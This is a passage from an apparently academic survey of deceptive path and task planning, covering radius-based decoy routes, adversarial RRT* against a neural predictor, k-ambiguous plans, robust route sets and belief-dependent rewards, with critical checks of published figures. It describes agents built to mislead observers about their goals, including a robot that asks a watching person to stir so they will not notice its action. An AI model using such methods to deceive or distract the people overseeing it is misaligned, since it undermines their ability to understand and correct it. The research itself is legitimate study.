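On a plain grid, every move takes the agent either one step closer to R or one step further away, and each step away needs another step to make up for it. A deceptive action therefore always adds 2 to the cost, and any path with a detour, including path B, scores exactly 0.5, whether it has one wrong move or a hundred. In the grid navigation experiments of Price and colleagues, no method averages more than 0.50 over the ten problems, and every average is a multiple of 0.05, as a mixture of zeros and halves would give. However, they print a score of 0.8 for some detours in a small grid example, with an optimal cost of 6, one deceptive action and a deception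 cost of 0.25. Those figures imply a plan of 8 actions, for which their own definitions give a Q of 0.125 and an S of 0.5.

The score is more informative where actions interact in less regular ways, but the plans with the highest scores do not always mislead the observer most. Price and colleagues also tested their plans on goal recognisers and measured how much of each plan was completed without the recogniser ranking the real goal first. In their package-delivery problems, the method with the best deception score (0.85) kept the real goal out of first place for 69% of the plan against a recogniser called Mirroring. A simple detour via a decoy scored 0.72 but did so for 90% of the plan.

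An advantage of leaving out the observer is that the ratios don't depend on a guess about how she reasons. But the actions defined as deceptive may not coincide with the moments when she is deceived. On path B, only the four moves from (6,0) to D are deceptive by this definition. The moves from D up to (10,3) count as truthful because they bring the agent closer to R, but the observer still gives R a probability of 0.12 or less throughout them.

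### Uncertainty and false belief

By this definition, paths A and C contain no deception because both are optimal. Price and colleagues intend this result for A. They argue that an ambiguous action, which leaves the observer believing that the real goal is one of several possibilities, is "essentially truthful" because her belief is correct. On path A, she gives each goal a probability of 0.5 at the start and still does so six moves later, so she has learned nothing but has not come to believe anything false. Masters and Sardina nevertheless count all six moves as deceptive.

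A low probability for the real goal is therefore weak evidence that the observer has a false belief. With five destinations, a probability of 0.2 or a low score for her accuracy may mean only that she has no idea which one is the real goal. The simulation gap is a better test, because a positive gap means she rates some decoy above the real goal. In Liu and colleagues' computer experiments, the average gap was negative for every agent, including the deceptive ones. On average, the deceptive agents made the real goal less obvious without making a decoy look more likely than the real goal.

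Whether this matters depends on what the observer will do. A controller who sends the assassin only when she is confident will do nothing while the convoy is on the tied squares of path A, so the convoy is safe there. If she has to choose at once, she will be right half the time, and the convoy would be better off on path B. None of these scores includes the consequences of the observer's decision, which is why Ornik and Topcu put her beliefs into the agent's reward.

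A deceptive plan's score means little unless it is compared with the score an honest plan gets from the same observer, because even a real error by the observer may not be caused by the agent. Price and colleagues ran Mirroring on optimal plans for their grid problems, and it did not rank the real goal first for 72% of the plan. For a second recogniser, which also checked the necessary intermediate steps for each goal, the figure was only 31%. In Liu and colleagues' study with human participants, who knew that they might be deceived, even the honest agent had a positive simulation gap early on, presumably because people expected a trick.

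## Searching for deceptive paths on a map

A path's extent depends on how close the agent gets to its real goal before the deception ends. To find the closest possible point, a planner could search outward from the real goal, calculating the observer's probabilities at every node until it reached a deceptive one. Masters and Sardina found a much shorter method, a formula that needs only the lengths of a few shortest routes. It gives a distance from the real goal within which every step is truthful.

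### The radius of maximum probability

They call this distance the radius of maximum probability, because the real goal is the most likely candidate everywhere within it. The radius is measured in travel cost, so the region may not be circular on a map with obstacles.

Suppose there is one decoy D and the real goal is R. Let a be the cheapest cost from the start to R, b the cheapest cost from the start to D, and c the cheapest cost from R to D. The observer rates the two goals equally likely wherever their cost differences are equal. Now place the agent on a cheapest route between R and D, at a distance r from R. It is then c − r from D. The cost difference is r − a for R and (c − r) − b for D, so the goals tie when

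r − a = c − r − b,

which gives

r = (c + a − b) / 2.

On the example grid, R is 8 moves from D and both are 10 moves from the start, so r = (8 + 10 − 10) / 2 = 4.

This locates a tie on one particular route. We can use the triangle inequality to show that no deceptive node lies closer to R. A journey from R to D through another node cannot cost less than the cheapest journey from R to D, so an agent at a distance x from R is at least c − x from D, and the cost difference for D is at least c − x − b. If x is smaller than r, this is more than x − a, the cost difference for R, so the observer favours R. The argument relies on every journey costing the same in both directions. On a map with one-way streets, a deceptive node could lie inside the calculated radius.

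With several decoys, the formula gives a different radius for each. The planner uses the smallest, because R is certain to be more likely than every decoy only inside that radius. The last deceptive point of a path is a deceptive node, so it cannot lie inside the radius. The greatest possible extent is therefore *a* minus the radius. On the example grid, this is 10 − 4 = 6, which paths A and B both achieve.

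The formula also shows which decoys are useful. If a decoy lies on an optimal route from the start to R, the radius equals the distance from the decoy to R, so the agent is exposed as soon as it has passed the decoy. If R lies on an optimal route from the start to the decoy, the radius is zero, as with the earlier decoy at (6,8), where (4 + 10 − 14) / 2 = 0.

A map may have no node at exactly the calculated distance. The formula then gives a lower bound on the radius, and the planner moves back along the lowest-cost route from R towards the decoy until it reaches a node, which Masters and Sardina call the target node. With three decoys, the whole calculation requires finding the lowest route cost between seven pairs of nodes and uses no probabilities.

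### Why the radius does not determine the route

Five squares on the example grid are 4 moves from both R and D: (6,0), (7,1), (8,2), (9,3) and (10,4). The goals tie on all five, and each square lies on a shortest route between R and D, so any of them could be the target node. The shortest paths through them to R take 10, 12, 14, 16 and 18 moves respectively. The extent is 6 for all five, so a planner that uses only extent has no basis for choosing the 10-move path over the others.

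The target node depends on which of the equally short routes between R and D the route-finding program returns. If the route goes down from R and then right, the target is (6,0). If the route goes right and then down, the target is (10,4), and the agent travels 8 more moves for the same extent.

Paths to the same target node can differ in how deceptive they are. The agent can reach a target at (7,1) in 8 moves either by walking along the bottom row to (7,0) and stepping up, or by stepping up to (0,1) and walking along that row. Every square on the bottom-row route is deceptive, but the other route is the weakly deceptive one described earlier, which has seven truthful squares near its start.

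### Four ways to plan the journey

Masters and Sardina compare four strategies that all aim to maximise extent but differ in how the agent reaches the target node.

The decoy route goes to the decoy that gives the smallest radius and then to the real goal, R, taking a lowest-cost route for each part. Every step up to the target node is deceptive. On the way to the decoy, no goal can have a lower cost difference than the decoy, because each step brings the agent closer to the decoy by the step's full length. On the way from the decoy to R, the decoy stays at least as likely as R until the agent reaches the radius. The drawbacks are that the detour is long and that passing the decoy without stopping would alert a human observer. People also come up with this strategy themselves. Masters and Sardina mention a study in which people drew routes on paper while imagining that they were under surveillance,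 and "straight towards decoy" was one of the 38 strategies that the researchers identified.

The direct route goes from the start to the target node and then to R, again taking a lowest-cost path for each part, so no path to R through the target node has a lower total cost. But the planner doesn't account for what the observer believes along the way, so it could return either of the two routes to (7,1).

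The biased search also goes to the target node, but it favours routes on the decoy's side. It uses A*, which decides where to search next by adding the distance travelled so far to an estimate of the distance remaining. If a node appears closer to R than to the decoy, the planner multiplies the estimate by a constant greater than 1, which makes the node less attractive. With a target at (7,1) and a constant of 2, the step to (1,0) scores 1 + 7 = 8 and the step to (0,1) scores 1 + 14 = 15, so the search continues along the bottom row. This is only a rough test for truthful nodes because it compares the remaining distances, whereas the observer also considers how far each goal was from the start. The two comparisons agree on the example grid because R and D are equally far from the start.

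The pruned search removes every truthful node from the map, then finds an optimal route to the target node through the remaining nodes. A route always exists because the decoy route survives the pruning. From the target node, the agent takes an optimal route to R, and every step after the target is truthful. The resulting path has the greatest possible extent and no truthful steps before its last deceptive point. Masters and Sardina use this path to argue against the common idea that deceptive paths must be full of loops and detours.

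They describe these paths as optimal among deceptive paths, but they are optimal only among paths through the chosen target node. If the target is (10,4), the pruned search on the example grid returns a path with a cost of 18. Path A has a cost of 10, with the same extent, and is just as free of early truthful steps. A planner could avoid the higher cost by pruning the map and searching for the lowest-cost route to any of the five tied squares.

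### What each strategy costs

Masters and Sardina tested the strategies on the 50 game-map problems used for the optimal routes described earlier. They used two maps and added three goals at random locations to each problem. For each problem, they computed one path per strategy and cut it off at the radius. They then ran Ramírez and Geffner's recogniser at six points along the remaining part. The table shows the percentage of paths whose step at each point was deceptive.

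| Strategy | Mean cost | Extra cost | 10% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal path | 215.9 | – | 78% | 68% | 40% | 32% | 22% | 12% |
| Decoy route | 375.2 | 74% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Direct route | 245.2 | 14% | 92% | 88% | 76% | 72% | 62% | 74% |
| Biased search | 245.6 | 14% | 90% | 90% | 72% | 66% | 68% | 70% |
| Pruned search | 248.7 | 15% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

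The decoy route and the pruned search are designed to be deceptive up to the target node, so their perfect scores are expected. The useful result is that pruning gave the same protection as a trip to the decoy with about a fifth of the extra distance, making the path only 1.4% longer than the direct route.

The direct route was deceptive on 62% of paths at the 90% point and on 74% at the 99% point, so at least six of the 50 paths must have gone from truthful back to deceptive. During the truthful steps, an observer could have acted on her correct guess, even though the last deceptive point came later. The biased search was no more deceptive overall than the direct route, scoring slightly higher at two of the six points and slightly lower at the other four.

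Pruning was slow, however. The mean time to generate a path was 0.208 for the optimal path, 1.378 for the decoy route, 1.997 for the direct route, 1.924 for the biased search and 1,423.8 for the pruned search. Masters and Sardina give no unit, but the pruned search took about 700 times as long as the direct route. They attribute this to their program, which recalculated the observer's probabilities at each node during the search. A heat map prepared in advance would reduce each check to a lookup. One search outwards from each goal supplies all the path costs the heat map needs, so an agent that often operates in the same area would need to prepare it only once for each set of candidate goals.

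### Planning against a neural network

A graph describes a road network well, but it is less suited to a drone or a boat, which can move in any direction but cannot turn on the spot. In *Adversarial Sampling-Based Motion Planning*, Nichols, Jimenez and colleagues (2022) plan paths for a vehicle that moves forward at a constant speed and has a fixed minimum turning radius. Their observer is a neural network trained on examples to predict destinations.

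They start from a standard algorithm called RRT* (the letters stand for "rapidly-exploring random tree"). The algorithm builds a tree of possible movements that branches out from the start. In each round it

1. picks a random point in the area,
2. connects the point to whichever nearby branch reaches it at the lowest total cost, provided that no obstacle is in the way,
3. tries to extend the path from the new point to the goal,
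4. checks whether the vehicle could reach any neighbouring points more cheaply through the new one, and reconnects them if so.

After a fixed number of rounds, it returns the cheapest complete path. Normally the cost is the path's length. Adversarial RRT*, the version that Nichols and colleagues propose, changes the cost of each short stretch of path to

length × (1 − αD),

where D is a deception score for that stretch and α, between 0 and 1, sets how much deception counts. They try two versions of D. One is the simulation gap, and the other is the entropy over the goals, scaled so that its maximum is 1.

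For example, suppose the algorithm uses the simulation gap with α = 0.6. If the network gives the most likely decoy a probability of 0.8 and the real goal 0.1, D is 0.7 and a metre of path has a cost of 1 − 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.58. If it gives the real goal 0.9 and the most likely decoy 0.05, D is −0.85 and the cost rises to 1.51. The algorithm will accept a longer path if the extra distance keeps the network's prediction wrong. Because a stretch of path never has a negative cost, this formula doesn't reward an agent simply for using up distance, unlike the total that Xu and colleagues maximise, which can.

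The planner cannot look inside the observer's network, so Nichols and colleagues trained a second network to stand in for it. Both are LSTM networks with the same design, each trained on its own set of 40,000 near-optimal RRT* paths to five goals on a fixed map. The planner uses the stand-in while it builds the tree, and the experiments measure how well the resulting paths deceive the real observer. The test is fairly favourable to the planner because the two networks differ only in their random starting values and the honest paths they were trained on.

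An LSTM network's prediction at a given place depends on the route taken there, which complicates step 4. When the algorithm reconnects a point, it also changes the route to every point further along that branch, so it has to run the network again for all of them. Ordinary RRT* is mathematically guaranteed to approach the shortest possible path given enough rounds, but Nichols and colleagues acknowledge that their version may never find the path with the lowest combined cost.

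They measured how often the observer's top choice was correct, averaged over each path, with 500 paths on each of three maps. On ordinary RRT* paths she was right 46% of the time. The entropy score reduced this to about 17%, and the simulation gap reduced it to 10% with paths no more than 16% longer than optimal. Random guessing among five goals would be right 20% of the time, so entropy left the observer about as accurate as guessing. The simulation gap made her less accurate than that, so she must have been favouring decoys.

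However, some of these errors may have come from unfamiliar path shapes, because the network had been trained only on near-optimal paths. Nichols and colleagues also tested plain RRT, an older algorithm that isn't designed to find short or deceptive paths. Its paths were about 40% longer than optimal, and they lowered the network's accuracy slightly more than the entropy score did. Plain RRT still lowered accuracy less than the simulation gap did, even though its paths were much longer.

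In another test, a vehicle had to deliver valuable cargo to one of the five goals before a pirate got there. The pirate had an identical vehicle and started near the centre of the goals. Once a second, it received the network's latest prediction and headed for the goal rated most likely. The cargo arrived first on 52.8% of ordinary RRT* paths, 75.4% of paths planned with the simulation gap and 74% of those planned with entropy. The deceptive paths thus cut the pirate's success rate roughly in half, even though they gave it more time. The similar results for the two deception scores suggest that a pirate who keeps changing course loses nearly as much time as one who goes to the wrong place.

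The gains were smaller and required longer detours in a simulated drone delivery over an area 10 kilometres square, with the drone flying at 90 metres per second. Using the simulation gap reduced the observer's accuracy from 47% to 19%, with paths 29% longer than optimal. Using entropy reduced it to 27%, with paths 22% longer.

### Several agents at once

When several agents move together, the observer can learn from the whole group, and one agent's movements can support another's deception. This idea dates back to the drones of Root and colleagues (2005). *Deceptive Planning for Resource Allocation* (Chen, Savas and colleagues, 2022) considers a team that must spread out over several target locations while an adversary tries to predict the final distribution and respond to it. The team hides how many agents will end up at each location, which no single agent's destination reveals. It first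 moves as if aiming for a false distribution, then switches to the real one.

*Receding Horizon Multi-Agent Deceptive Path Planner* (Fang, Sadler and Blum, 2026) extends path planning to teams. Each agent plans only a few steps ahead instead of computing a complete path in advance. It lists every possible sequence of K moves, gives each sequence a cost C, and picks one at random with probability proportional to e^(−λC). It then carries out some or all of those moves and repeats the process from its new position. A larger constant λ makes the choice less random. If one sequence has cost 1 and another has cost 2, the first is about 2.2 times as likely to be picked when λ is 0.8, and about 163,000 times as likely when λ is 12.

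The cost is a weighted sum of progress towards the real goal and a deception term, with optional terms for deadlines and smooth movement. For simulation (which Fang and colleagues call exaggeration), the deception term rewards each move that brings the agent closer to the decoy. For ambiguity, it penalises the difference between the agent's distances to the two goals. Neither version calculates what the observer believes. The ambiguity term keeps the agent equally far from both goals, but an observer who uses cost differences is undecided at such a position only if the start was also equally far from both.

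The planner has no equivalent of the radius either, so the designers decide when the deception should end. In one set of simulations on a 375-by-375 grid, the agent switches deception on after 40 steps and off again 300 steps later, either abruptly or with a gradual change over 100 steps at one end. Because its plans are short, the agent can adapt on the way. Fang and colleagues show it avoiding an obstacle and following a decoy that moves during the journey, without recomputing a whole path. In a simple example, they also tuned the planner so that, with λ = 12, its paths closely followed the path from Savas and colleagues' planner, which optimises the whole journey at once.

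For a team, the planner assigns a cost to every combination of the agents' sequences, including terms that depend on several agents together, and picks one combination at random in the same way. With four possible moves and K = 3, one agent has 64 sequences, two agents have 4,096 combinations, and four have nearly 17 million. If no cost term links the agents, each can plan separately, and the computation grows only in proportion to team size. Otherwise, Fang and colleagues suggest discarding unpromising sequences early.

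In the first team example, two agents share a movement budget of 1,500 units, of which they may use 450 for deceptive detours. When both agents use the budget at the same rate, they deviate by similar amounts. When one agent uses four times as much of the budget for a detour of the same length, the other does more of the deceiving. The team can thus assign deception to whichever member uses the least budget for it.

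In another example, two pairs of robots each carry a rigid bar through a door. One pair goes straight to door A. The other heads towards door A before turning to door B, its real goal. The robots in each pair must stay exactly one bar's length apart at every step, but nothing in the cost function connects the two pairs, so the deceptive pair would plan the same kind of detour if the honest pair were absent.

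The agents depend on one another more in a volleyball example, where attackers try to hide which side of the court the attack will come from. The cost function penalises any arrangement other than three runners on the false side and one on the true side. If S_F and S_T are the numbers of runners on the two sides, the penalty is

12(S_F − 3)² + 12(S_T − 1)².

Splitting the runners three to one has no penalty, and splitting them evenly has a penalty of 24. No runner has a fixed role, so whichever one is well placed can stay on the true side while the others draw the defence away. In several hundred simulations, the runners formed this pattern with either side as the false one.

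These simulations show that the agents move as intended, but they do not show that an observer would be deceived. Fang and colleagues assume a passive observer and do not report a recogniser's accuracy for any example. For the single agent avoiding an obstacle, they measure whether it points more towards the decoy than the real goal, and on average it did in all 500 runs. In the volleyball example, the designers chose the three-to-one split because they expected it to mislead the blockers, but the cost function does not model how blockers would react.

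## Hiding the goal in general task planning

On a map, the observer can usually see where the agent is. In other tasks the observer, like the one at the port, may learn only that something has happened. Kulkarni and colleagues designed their planner for this situation. It looks for actions that reach the real goal while giving the observer only information that fits several goals.

### Signals that fit more than one action

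In this framework, each action gives the observer a signal determined by the action and the state it leads to. Different pairs of action and resulting state can give the same signal. The observer knows the starting state, the possible actions, the candidate goals and the signal each action would give, but she does not see the actions themselves.

From the signals, she works out a belief state, which is the set of all states the world could be in. When a new signal arrives, she

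1. takes each state in the current set,
2. works out where every possible action would lead from there,
3. keeps the resulting states for which the action would have given the signal she received.

Suppose three blocks, A, B and C, lie on a table, and a sensor reports "picked up" or "stacked" without naming the blocks. The six candidate goals are A on B, A on C, B on A, B on C, C on A and C on B. The agent wants A on B, so it picks up A and stacks it on B. The observer knows the initial state. After "picked up", three states are possible, because the agent could be holding any of the blocks. After "stacked", six are possible, because each block could be on either of the other two. Each of the six states satisfies a different candidate goal, so the observer has learned nothing from the signals about which goal the agent had.

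Now suppose the sensor identifies the lifted block. After the first signal, the observer knows the agent is holding A, and after the second, only two states remain: A on B and A on C. A sensor that also identified the block underneath would leave only one state. As the book *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) notes, coarse observations make it easier to hide a goal, and fine-grained ones can make hiding it impossible.

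A plan that reaches the real goal is k-ambiguous if at least k candidate goals, including the real one, each hold in some state of the observer's final set. The same two-action plan is therefore 6-ambiguous with the first sensor and 2-ambiguous with the second.

Kulkarni and colleagues also allow for an agent that can give a signal without doing anything. If the agent in the example could fake the signal "picked up A", the observer would still have to consider it possible that all three blocks are on the table.

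### What k does and does not measure

The planner stops at the first plan it finds that meets the threshold k, rather than maximising a probability or an entropy. A designer could still find the most ambiguous plan available by raising k until the planner fails. The planner also counts goals without weighting them by plausibility.

An earlier version of the paper illustrates this with a tower of four blocks, which from top to bottom are B, C, A and D. The real goal is A on B, and the decoys are B on C and D on C. The shortest plan takes six actions, in which the agent puts B and C on the table and then stacks A on B. If the sensor reports the type of action but not the block, the observer can still work out that B and C are on the table and that D has not moved, so A on B is the only one of the three goals that can hold.

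For k = 3, the planner of Kulkarni and colleagues adds six more actions. The agent picks up C and puts it back, does the same with D, and finally stacks C on D, which leaves all three goals possible. The last two actions would have been enough, because the observer cannot tell which block the agent moved. The planner searches for a plan that meets the threshold, not for the shortest one. Kulkarni and colleagues call some of the actions in these plans "time-wasting".

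B on C was already true at the start, so an observer who expected efficient behaviour would doubt that an agent taking the tower apart had that goal. It still counts towards k as much as any other goal. Kulkarni and colleagues also give a 12-action plan for a sensor that identifies the block in the agent's gripper. That plan never lifts D, so the observer can rule out D on C. By the paper's own definition, the plan leaves two goals possible instead of the required three.

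The observer in this framework receives the signals only after the agent has finished, so k-ambiguity guarantees nothing about the intermediate steps. In the tower example, an observer watching live would know after six actions that A on B was the only candidate goal the agent could have achieved so far. If she could intervene then, the six extra actions would come too late to hide the goal. But the ambiguity lasts after the plan ends, unlike on a fully visible map.

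### How the planner searches

An ordinary planner can discard a second route to a state it has already reached. Doing so could be a mistake when the goal must stay hidden, because two routes to the same state can leave the observer with different beliefs. The two loading orders at the port have the same effect on the dock, but only one hides which crate went. If the planner tried the revealing order first and discarded the other as a duplicate, it would miss the solution.

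Kulkarni and colleagues solve this by labelling each point in the search with a small set of states, made up of the agent's real state and some of the other states the observer considers possible. The size of the set, Δ, starts at 1, so the label contains only the real state and the planner explores only one route to it. If the search fails, the planner increases Δ by 1 to tell more routes apart, then searches again. By the time Δ equals the total number of states, the planner has covered every possibility. In the faster version they tested, the planner also stores the observer's complete belief state at each point, which often lets it recognise a solution while Δ is still small.

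The planner chooses k − 1 decoys and accepts a plan when the agent's own state satisfies its target goal and each decoy holds in some state of the observer's set. It decides where to search next by adding two estimated distances, one from the agent's state to its target and one from the observer's set to the decoy that is hardest to reach. In the three-block example with the sensor that names the lifted block, suppose the agent has just picked up A. The real goal is one action away. If the decoy is A on C, it is also one action away, so the total is 2. If the decoy is C on B, the agent would have to put A down, pick up C and stack it, so the total is 4. If no plan works for the chosen decoys, the planner tries another combination, and it can reduce k as a last resort.

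### How hard the problem is

Kulkarni and colleagues prove that deciding whether a suitable plan exists is EXPSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems that can be solved with memory that grows exponentially with the length of the problem's description. The difficulty comes from the number of belief states. Ten true-or-false facts allow 1,024 states of the world, but a belief state can be any set of these, and there are more than 10³⁰⁸ such sets. Classical planning is PSPACE-complete, so the memory it needs grows only polynomially.

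However, Kulkarni and colleagues' hardness proof applies to the framework as a whole, which also includes legible planning. A legible plan makes the agent's goal clear by leaving at most j candidate goals possible. The proof uses a plan that leaves exactly one. To rule out a goal, the planner has to check every state the observer considers possible.

A k-ambiguous plan only has to keep k goals possible. A program can search for one by following k histories side by side, one real and the others imaginary, that all give the same signals but each satisfy a different candidate goal at the end. In the three-block example, one history ends with A on B and another with C on A, and both give "picked up" and then "stacked". Storing k states takes only k times as much memory as storing one, so deciding whether a k-ambiguous plan exists is in PSPACE. Hiding a goal is therefore easier than the theorem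 suggests, although the problem can still take a very long time to solve.

### Tests and a robot demonstration

Kulkarni and colleagues used different test problems in the two versions of their paper. The earlier version has 15 problems from BlocksWorld, 10 from Storage, where a hoist moves crates, and 10 from Gripper, where a robot carries objects between rooms. The sensors hide which block the agent moves, or which storage area or room it is in. The published version has 50 problems each from Blocksworld, Logistics (deliveries by truck and aeroplane) and Driverlog (deliveries by trucks that need drivers), and its sensors report only the type of action. Each action gives one signal, so the number of signals equals the plan length.

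| Problems | k | Mean time, seconds | Mean plan length | Mean optimal length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlocksWorld, earlier version | 5 | 32.2 | 9.3 | not given |
| Storage | 5 | 37.7 | 7.8 | not given |
| Gripper | 5 | 56.5 | 6.9 | not given |
| Blocksworld, published version | 3 | 196.9 | 12.3 | 9.6 |
| Logistics | 3 | 206.1 | 28.6 | 23.7 |
| Driverlog | 3 | 145.0 | 14.3 | 11.2 |

In the published tests, ambiguous plans were 21% to 28% longer than optimal ones. Computing time increased by more, since finding an optimal plan took only 1 to 8 seconds on average. Part of the increase comes from a step that protects against observers who rerun the planner. Without that step, the Blocksworld time falls to 122.7 seconds. The averages exclude 25 of the 150 problems, on which the planner reached its 20-minute limit while looking for an ambiguous or a legible plan. Most of the solved problems needed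 only Δ = 1.

In BlocksWorld and Gripper, the standard deviation of the earlier times is more than twice the mean, so a few hard problems probably account for much of the average. These tests don't measure whether an observer is fooled. The plans are ambiguous by construction, as long as the real observer receives exactly the signals in the model.

Kulkarni and colleagues also demonstrated a 2-ambiguous plan on a Fetch robot, which has wheels and one arm. The robot had to put sugar in a cup without revealing whether it was adding sugar or salt. Its table held a labelled container of salt and an unlabelled container of sugar. The robot first asked the person watching to stir, which was meant to distract them, and then poured from the unlabelled container. In the model, an inattentive person notices only that the robot picked up and poured some ingredient. In the legible version, the robot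 asked the person to pass the labelled sugar, which made them pay attention. The deceptive plan works partly by changing what the observer can perceive, but the designers built the distraction's effect into the model and did not measure it.

### Deceiving an observer who sees every action

Price and colleagues study the opposite case, in which the observer sees everything the agent does. The agent can still mislead the observer through the order of its actions or by taking detours, as it can on a map. But a package-delivery problem has no obvious equivalent of driving towards the wrong town, so Price and colleagues find substitutes that exist in any classical planning problem.

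A landmark is a fact that must become true at some point in every plan for a goal. If a locked door guards the only way to a room, holding the key is a landmark for reaching the room. A planner can therefore suggest a decoy goal by achieving the decoy's landmarks. In the problem with coloured keys and padlocks, one of the two plans described earlier starts with the decoy whose landmarks are most similar to the real goal's, and the other starts with only the landmarks that both goals share. A third plan achieves the shared landmarks, then those that only the decoy needs, and then those that only the real goal needs, at a cost of 36. A fourth ignores the landmarks that only the decoy needs and achieves the real goal's landmarks in order of how many candidate goals need them. It has a cost of 34, compared with 24 for an optimal plan.

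The other substitutes are intermediate states chosen for their distances to the goals. A centroid has the lowest average distance to the candidate goals, and a minimum covering state has the lowest maximum distance. If three towns lie along a straight road at kilometres 0, 1 and 10, the centroid is the town at kilometre 1, which is 3.3 km from the towns on average. The minimum covering state is at kilometre 5, which is at most 5 km from every town. The agent follows an optimal plan to one of these states, then another from there to its real goal.

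On the example grid, the minimum covering states for goals R and D are the five squares 4 moves from both. These squares are also the possible target nodes in Masters and Sardina's method, but only because both goals are equally far from the start. The target node depends on where the agent starts as well as on the goals, while a minimum covering state depends only on the goals.

Price and colleagues try four versions of each kind of state. One uses all the candidate goals, one leaves out the real goal to draw attention away from it, and one uses only the real goal and the goal nearest the start. The fourth looks instead for a state far from the goals. With the four landmark methods, this makes twelve methods. The baseline is the simple detour via the decoy closest to the real goal.

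They tested all of these methods on ten problems each from grid navigation, blocks world and logistics, with three candidate goals per problem. For some of the methods, the table gives the mean plan cost and the percentage of the plan during which a recogniser did not rank the real goal first. This is the stricter of the two recognisers they used, because it also checks each goal's landmarks.

| Method | Grid: cost | Grid: not first | Blocks: cost | Blocks: not first | Logistics: cost | Logistics: not first |
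|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal plan | 6.8 | 31% | 8.0 | 33% | 13.7 | 40% |
| Closest decoy first | 14.0 | 83% | 17.7 | 79% | 21.3 | 91% |
| Most similar decoy first | 15.6 | 85% | 21.9 | 79% | 22.3 | 91% |
| Shared landmarks first | 6.8 | 31% | 13.0 | 40% | 17.5 | 40% |
| Most common landmarks first | 6.8 | 31% | 17.2 | 37% | 17.8 | 40% |
| Centroid of all goals | 10.8 | 69% | 10.8 | 42% | 16.7 | 41% |
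| Centroid without the real goal | 11.6 | 73% | 12.6 | 57% | 22.9 | 78% |
| Covering state for the real goal and the goal nearest the start | 8.2 | 75% | 12.0 | 41% | 16.0 | 54% |

Fully achieving a decoy goal before turning to the real one misled this recogniser most in every domain, but it raised plan cost by 55% to 174%. Reordering the landmarks alone had very little effect. In blocks world, starting with the most common landmarks more than doubled plan cost and misled the recogniser only four percentage points more than an optimal plan did.

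On the grid, the covering state in the last row seems to offer the best trade-off, because it kept the real goal from ranking first for 75% of the plan and added only 21% to the plan's cost. Its deception score was just 0.10, so the score is again a poor guide to what a recogniser concludes.

Price and colleagues recommend the simple detour for navigation and landmarks for more complex domains. They favour centroids and covering states where long detours would be impractical, but these states take longer to compute. In logistics, finding a plan via a centroid took up to 151 seconds on average, compared with 1.4 seconds for the most similar decoy. With ten problems per domain, small differences between the methods may be due to chance.

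### A guarantee for a whole set of routes

A detour via a decoy stops working once the observer learns that the agent always makes one. Bernardini, Fagnani and Franco (2020), in *An Optimization Approach to Robust Goal Obfuscation*, ask how close an agent can get to its destination before an observer who knows all its possible routes can be certain where it is going. They therefore plan for all destinations at once. The agent fixes a set of routes with at least one to each destination, and for each journey it picks at random among the routes to its real destination.

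A route gives its destination away at the first point where every route in the set that fits what the observer has seen leads to the same place. The distance still to go from there is the disclosing distance. Bernardini and colleagues judge a set by its worst route, so the set's disclosing distance, λ, is the largest for any of its routes. The cost of the set is also a worst case: the largest ratio between a route's length and the shortest possible length to the same destination. They then solve two optimisation problems, which are to find

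- the cheapest set whose disclosing distance is at most λ,
- the set with the smallest disclosing distance for a given limit on cost.

On the example grid, both routes can follow the bottom row to (6,0), where the route to R turns up to (6,1) and the route to D continues to (7,0). Each of these last two squares is 3 moves from its route's goal, so λ is 3. The cost is 1 because both routes are as short as possible. No set of routes can have a smaller λ, even with unlimited detours, because the routes have to split somewhere and every square on the grid is at least 4 moves from one of the two goals.

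The same kind of limit exists on every map. Bernardini and colleagues prove that no budget can reduce λ below a minimum that depends on how close together the destinations are, and that a large enough budget always reaches this minimum. They also prove that an optimal set of routes needs only two patterns. Two destinations that are close together can protect each other if their routes stay together until shortly before the end. An isolated destination needs three routes that pass close to it together. One then turns off to it, while the other two continue to a pair of destinations that protect each other.

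The second pattern is inefficient because an agent bound for one of the other two destinations must sometimes detour past the isolated one. If agents never made this detour, an observer who knew the routes could identify an agent's goal as soon as it approached the isolated destination.

An agent can keep an observer from being certain of its destination and still leave one destination more likely than the others. Suppose there are three equally likely destinations, one isolated and two close together. Each of the two has a direct route and a route past the isolated one, and an agent going to either picks one of its two routes with equal probability. An observer who sees the agent near the isolated destination can't be certain that it is going there, but the probability that it is has risen from one third to one half.

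Bernardini and colleagues compare their sets of paths with a method by Keren, Gal and Karpas, which chooses separately for each goal the path that could stay ambiguous longest. On a 10-by-10 grid with four destinations, an observer who has learned that method's paths can identify one of the destinations from the start. Bernardini and colleagues' method finds a set of paths with the same cost that keeps this destination hidden for four steps, whatever the observer has learned.

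Their algorithm is exact and fairly fast. With 12 destinations, it took under 4 minutes on average on a 200 by 200 grid and around 6 minutes on a 256 by 256 map of Denver. In the plotted examples, the agent travels much less once λ passes certain values, because it can then use forks that take less travel to reach. An agent that accepts being exposed slightly earlier may therefore save a great deal of travel.

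The method also works if the observer sees the agent only at some locations, such as crossroads with cameras. The planner removes the hidden locations and directly joins the visible ones wherever a hidden route connects them. Bernardini and colleagues state that their results extend to task planning if the observer sees each state completely or not at all, which excludes the vague signals from the port. They tested the method only on maps, where the planner can list every location. A planning problem with 40 facts, about the size of the largest in Kulkarni and colleagues' earlier tests, can have up to about a trillion states, so the algorithm would need a more compact way to represent them.

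## Rewards that depend on the observer's belief

A convoy that hides its destination for most of the journey gains nothing if the observer works it out near the end and still has time to act. Ornik and Topcu account for this by making the agent's reward depend on the observer's response. Their agent has no separate deception score, so it misleads the observer only when doing so increases its total reward.

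### An ordinary decision problem with more states

Ornik and Topcu replace an MDP's ordinary reward, R(s, a), with a belief-induced reward, L(s, B, a), which also depends on the observer's current belief B. In the bank robbery example, B is the bank where the police expect the robbers. L is zero unless the robbers are at their real target. When they are, the sign of L depends on whether the police have guessed correctly.

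The agent's behaviour changes the belief as well as the state. Let f(s, B, a, B′) be the probability that the belief changes from B to B′ when the agent takes action a in state s. The agent looks for the policy that maximises

E[ Σ L(sₜ, Bₜ, aₜ) ],

where the sum runs over the time steps from 0 to T and E stands for the expected value. This is an ordinary MDP whose states are pairs (s, B). Being at a junction while the police expect bank 2 is a different state from being at the same junction while they expect bank 3, and the best action may differ between the two. Standard methods for MDPs can find the optimal policy. With 100 locations and three possible beliefs, they have to deal with 300 pairs.

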